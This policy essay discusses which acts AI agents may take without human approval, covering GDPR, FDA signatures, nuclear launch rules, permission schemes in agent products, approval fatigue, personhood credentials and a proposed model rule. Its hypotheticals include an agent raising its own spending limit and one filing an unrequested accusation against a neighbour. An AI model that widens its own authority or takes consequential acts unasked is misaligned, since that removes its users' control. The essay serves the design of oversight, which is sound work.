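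Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

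In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision under the article if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid the article just by employing a clerk who follows the score.

Article 22 restricts the decisions organisations make about people, so it does not stop anyone from using an AI agent to make their own decisions. For example, a borrower's agent can choose which loan to apply for, even where the bank's software is not allowed to refuse the application by itself.

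The European Commission proposed changing the article in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU announced the member states' final position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the existing article still applies.

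Britain replaced its version on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A clerk who only presses a button should not count as meaningful involvement, but regulators and courts will have to work out how much thought is enough.

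American drug rules come closest to a traditional signature requirement. A technician in a tablet factory, for example, may have to sign an electronic record stating that a batch passed its tests. The Food and Drug Administration's rules, in eCFR's *§ 11.100 General requirements*, assign each electronic signature to one individual. The company must first verify that person's identity and can never reassign the signature. eCFR's *§ 11.200 Electronic signature components and controls* allows only the owner to use it. The signature needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password, unless it relies on a fingerprint or something similar. The company must also ensure that anyone trying to use a colleague's signature would need an accomplice.

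An AI agent could fill in the batch record under these rules, but the technician could not give it the code and password and let it sign. The rules, which date from 1997 and were still in force in June 2026, tie a signature to a person much more tightly than an autopen does, but they cannot ensure that the technician reads what they sign. After the first signature in a session, each later one needs only one of the two components, so signing fifty records might take a few minutes.

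The existing American rule on AI and nuclear weapons is only a statement of policy. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions to use these weapons. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, sets no procedure or penalty. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, in both informing and executing these decisions. Other nuclear powers have made similar statements, but the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major powers on enforcement.

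The United States may adopt a stricter rule. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

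The draft would still let AI help choose targets, so a president could make the final decision after software had reported an incoming attack, picked the targets and recommended a response. The administration has made only a promise, but that promise also covers the information that reaches the president.

### What AI products hold back

Companies that make AI agents have drawn up their own lists of acts that need a person. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) announced that the agent would ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and that the user would have to watch it perform certain tasks, such as sending emails. OpenAI also trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

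Google published a similar list in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025). The browser's agent would ask the user before it visited sensitive sites, such as those with banking or medical information, and before it signed in with a saved password. It would either ask before completing a purchase or sending a message, or leave that step to the user. The AI model had no direct access to the saved passwords.

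Anthropic's list for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, changed quickly. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the agent by default asked the user before changing any file or running any command. The company then introduced an "auto mode" in which software checks each action before it runs, so the user doesn't have to approve it. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode was the default for individual and team plans, though Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. If the checking software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

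Kai, an engineer interviewed in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses auto mode for all of his own coding. When the agent reviews another team's code on his behalf, he turns auto mode off and reads each comment before it goes out. He can fix his own files if the agent damages them, but he cannot take back a careless comment once a colleague has read it.

These lists are company policy, so companies can change them at any time, and they give little assurance to anyone else who deals with the agent. A shop that receives an order usually cannot tell whether the buyer saw a confirmation screen, watched the agent work, or did neither.

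### Choosing the acts and the consequences

A law could reserve for humans those irreversible acts that are serious enough that the person the agent acts for would want to be asked first. It could also reserve acts that accuse other people or change their legal position without their agreement, and acts that change the agent's own authority. Reserving every irreversible act would cover too much, because nobody can unsend even a routine email. Reserving every act that affects others would also be too broad, since buying the last concert ticket affects everyone who wanted it.

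Changes to the agent's own authority need a stricter rule than their immediate effects suggest. For example, a spending limit does not really constrain an agent that can raise it. Similarly, under American powers of attorney, the person holding the power can delegate it further only if the principal expressly allows it.

Lawmakers must then choose what the human has to do. For most acts, a personal decision is enough, and the agent can carry it out. Personal performance makes sense when the agent might otherwise forge the decision, as with a change to the agent's own limits. Personal appearance is the most burdensome requirement, and is justified mainly when someone nearby may be pressuring the person.

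Finally, breaking the rule must have a consequence. If the act is void, anyone who wants to rely on it has a strong reason to check that a human approved it, but an honest buyer may lose a house because of something the seller's software did. Making the company that supplies the agent liable keeps the deal in force and compensates the user, provided the company can pay. A fine also leaves the deal in force and suits harms spread over many people, but it depends on somebody discovering the breach. Declaring a physical act void, such as a missile launch, does not undo it, so the protection has to be in the machinery, for instance a switch that software cannot operate.

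### A model rule for five acts

The table below shows how a consumer law might treat five acts, from least to most serious. The agent could do all the preparation for each act, and a user could always ask for stricter limits. The provider is the company that supplies the agent.

| Act | What the human must do | If the agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Buying returnable goods above the user's spending limit | Decide: approve the seller, the goods and the total price | The user may cancel within 14 days, and the provider pays the costs |
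| Sending an official complaint about a named person | Decide: approve the exact text | The user may withdraw it, and the provider is liable for harm already done |
| Widening the agent's own authority | Decide and perform: make the change on a screen the agent cannot operate | The change is void |
| Contracting to sell or mortgage a home | Decide and perform: receive the final contract, wait a day and then sign it | The owner may cancel within 14 days of finding out |
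| Giving someone lasting control over one's money | Decide, perform and appear: sign after a private talk with an independent person | The grant is void unless a court excuses the defect |

In the first case, if an agent with a $100 spending limit found running shoes for $300, it would have to show the user the shop and the price. If it bought the shoes anyway, the user could return them, and the provider would pay for the postage and the shop's loss. The limit should apply to the month's total as well as to each purchase.

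An official complaint costs nothing to send, so a spending limit would not stop an agent from sending one. Suppose a tenant tells an agent to "sort out the noise upstairs", and the agent reports the neighbour to the council for running an illegal business. The council may start an inquiry before the tenant hears about it. Withdrawing the complaint would help, but the neighbour might already have lost a week's work, and the provider should pay for that. If the tenant had deliberately turned off the confirmation step, the tenant should pay instead.

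The change of authority is void because outsiders can easily check it. A shop that receives a request above the original limit could look at a live record that only the separate screen can update. If the record had no entry for the change, the shop would know that the user had not agreed.

Only the homeowner can cancel the house contract, because the rule exists to protect the owner. An owner who learns of the sale could abuse this right by waiting to see whether prices rise before deciding whether to cancel. The 14-day limit reduces that temptation. The right should also end once an honest buyer has completed the purchase, after which the owner would have a claim for money against the provider.

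The last case follows the English procedure for lasting powers of attorney but adds a private conversation, which the form does not currently guarantee. An independent human must hold this conversation, and an AI system could help by translating or suggesting questions.

### People who approve without reading

All five rules would fail if people approved whatever their agent proposed. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, but most of those requests were probably harmless, so even a careful reader would have approved nearly all of them. An Anthropic test, reported by the blog Hyrax, is better evidence of inattention. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's checking software stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

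The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Anthropic benefits from fewer interruptions, because customers who use auto mode get more work done, and testers may take less care than people protecting their own files. Even so, these two sources of bias would have to be very large for 13.6% to be consistent with a useful safeguard.

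The figure for plans is more encouraging. Before a long task, Claude Code can show the user an outline of the steps it will take, and users reject 39% of these plans. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and click through single requests by reflex. Some of the difference must come from the plans themselves, because an outline of a whole program contains more to disagree with than a command to list some files. But the figure does show that people don't approve everything an agent gives them. A reserved act should therefore look like a plan, with the whole transaction on one page and something to choose. It should also come up rarely, as it would for the widow, who might sell one house in twenty years. Nobody seems to have tested how carefully people read an agent's requests when they get only a few a year.

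*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, compares 41 policies that put a person in charge of checking a government algorithm with research on how people use such systems. People generally could not do this job. They deferred to the algorithm when it was wrong and overrode it when it was right. Green argues that these policies also do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and leave a junior official to take the blame. Green would require an agency to prove that the algorithm is suitable, and that human oversight works in practice, before using either.

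This applies fully to the stadium, where the two employees are there to catch the software's mistakes. If they cannot, the rule does not protect visitors. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, likewise warns in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that oversight depends on whether the overseer knows enough to notice a problem and has the authority to act on it. Regulators could measure how well the employees catch mistakes by adding known false matches to the queue and counting how many they miss. Airports already test their baggage screeners by projecting pictures of weapons onto the X-ray image.

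Green's evidence bears less directly on someone deciding about their own life. The widow only has to know whether she prefers a quick sale or a higher price. She does not have to predict anything or spot an error in a calculation. She could still press the button without thinking, which is why the model rule gives her a day with the contract first. But if she does read it, no evidence about officials and algorithms suggests that her answer would be wrong.

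### Proving that a human acted

A rule that reserves an act for humans needs a way to tell humans from software. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Personhood Credentials*. A trusted body, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential from it. It then issues a digital credential, which the person keeps on a phone. When a website requires proof, the phone produces a cryptographic message showing that it holds a valid credential, without revealing whose it is. The site can recognise the credential if it is used there again, but two sites cannot combine their records to find out that they have the same visitor.

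This would have stopped the student who flooded the net neutrality consultation, because he would have needed millions of credentials. It would also have kept genuine commenters anonymous, unlike an ordinary identity check.

But a credential shows only that a human obtained it at some point. Its owner could sell it, lose it to a thief or let an AI agent use it, and the website would receive the same valid message. The proposal discusses ways to discourage this, such as requiring a fingerprint each time, but a person can touch a sensor whenever the agent asks. If several bodies issue credentials, someone could collect one from each, but a single issuer could shut people out of much of the internet by mistake or on purpose.

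The answer depends on what is at stake. For public comments, a rough limit of one credential per person is good enough, because a few borrowed credentials would do little harm. The sale of a house requires proof of which person agreed, which the credential does not provide. The buyer's solicitor could instead phone the widow on a number that did not come from her agent. For lasting control over someone's money, meeting in person is still the best proof available.

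### Honest mistakes and people who cannot appear

Strict rules also hurt honest people. Suppose a man in hospital tells his AI agent aloud to accept an offer for his flat, and the agent signs the contract at once because the buyer is about to withdraw. The man is happy with the sale, but nobody followed the required procedure. A rule that made the sale void would let the buyer back out of a bargain that both sides had wanted.

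The model rule avoids this by giving only the owner a right to cancel, so the man can keep his sale by doing nothing. For lasting powers, where the person may no longer be able to confirm what they wanted, a court could excuse the defect, much as the proposed dispensing power would for wills. Some honest acts would still fail, and some families would pay a lawyer to save the others. Very few acts should be void for that reason, and the table lists only two.

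Having to appear in person is hardest on people who are ill, disabled or far from a town. It would be hard to defend making a farmer in the Highlands travel for a day so that an official can watch them sign something routine. The model rule requires a meeting only in the last case. The independent person could travel to the farmer, or use video if there is no particular reason to fear pressure at home. Public funds should cover the visit, because otherwise the poorest people would have the least access to a procedure meant to protect them.

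A badly worded ban on software could also exclude disabled people. Someone who cannot speak or hold a pen may communicate a decision by moving their eyes while a program turns the movements into words. "Perform" in the model rule should therefore mean that the person controls the act, using whatever equipment they normally use. Alabama's rule against artificial images in video notarisation could exclude someone who communicates through an avatar. A better rule would let the notary ask questions to find out who is choosing the answers.

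### When software judges better

In Anthropic's test, tired humans already do worse than software at spotting dangerous commands. They may soon do worse at checking faces or reading contracts too. If so, a law that reserved these tasks for humans would cause the mistakes it was meant to prevent.

The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), a summary by Senator Slotkin's office of a bill to limit military AI, argues that some decisions must stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". It gives the launch of nuclear weapons as one example, because of the scale of destruction they can cause.

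One argument for reserving nuclear launch decisions for a human is that nobody can test them on thousands of real cases, as Anthropic tested commands, so a claim that software decides better would rest mostly on simulations. Another is that a launch is a political choice about which losses a country will accept, and voters can hold a president responsible for it, at least in principle. The scale of the harm does not by itself favour a human, since a human's mistake would be just as terrible.

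When an act is reserved for humans only for the sake of accuracy, the reservation should depend on evidence about accuracy. If trials showed that one trained person and a second, independently built program caught more false matches than two people did, the EU should change article 14(5). Those trials would have no bearing on marriage, which requires the spouse's own consent.

The widow's house is a mixed case. Software may be much better than she is at predicting whether a buyer's mortgage will fall through, and she would be foolish to ignore its prediction. The agent should give her that prediction and let her decide whether she would rather have £13,000 more or be sure of moving before the winter.

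### Lists that go out of date

Any list of reserved acts will become outdated. If a legislature had copied Claude Code's March 2026 default into a statute, it would have made an ineffective safeguard mandatory. Rules can also outlast the reasons for them, as E-SIGN's exclusion of utility shut-off notices may have done.

A short list of reserved acts is easier to follow than general criteria such as "acts that are serious and hard to undo". Under general criteria, developers would have to guess how a court would treat each new kind of transaction, and a cautious company might ask for approval so often that its users stopped reading the requests. The list could expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it, and a regulator could add urgent cases in the meantime.

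An expiry date is risky because companies that find the rule expensive will lobby for it to lapse. The regulator should therefore have to publish figures before each renewal, including how often people refused a request and how many approved acts they later tried to undo. A refusal rate close to zero would be a good reason to test the rule with some deliberately bad proposals, since the rule might be useless or agents might have stopped making bad proposals.

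### Limits, cancellation and insurance

A spending limit provides some of the same protection without reserving any acts. Conventional software can enforce it, even while the user is asleep, and for ordinary shopping it is probably better than a confirmation screen. However, it does not restrict acts that cost nothing, such as the complaint about the neighbour, and it depends on the user choosing a sensible amount.

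A period for reversing the act lets the agent work at full speed and gives the user time to review what it did. A bank could hold the first payment to any new recipient for a day and notify the account holder. The recipient would bear some of the burden, because they could not safely spend the money or send the goods until the day was over. A reversal period also helps only users who check, and many customers with a right to cancel never use it.

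Making providers liable for wrong purchases has an advantage over reserving acts for humans. A liable provider has a reason to correct a fault and can do so for all its users at once, whereas a confirmation screen leaves each user to catch it separately. Insurance would help ensure that providers could pay. A legislature might never check whether human approval prevents losses, but insurers would have a reason to, and could charge more for agents that worked without approval.

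But somebody has to prove what went wrong, and a log that the agent's own framework wrote may be no more reliable than the foreclosure affidavits. Money is also a poor remedy for some losses. Even if a court valued the widow's house accurately, damages would not get her back into it.

A spending limit and a right of return would probably be enough for the shoes, so a legislature could leave that purchase off the list. The complaint needs liability as well as approval, since the neighbour never agreed to take any risk. None of the alternatives can replace the rule on the agent's own authority, because an agent that could change its own settings might raise the spending limit, give up the right to cancel or switch to a cheaper policy that covered less. Lasting control over someone's money poses a different problem, because that person may be unable to complain by the time something goes wrong.
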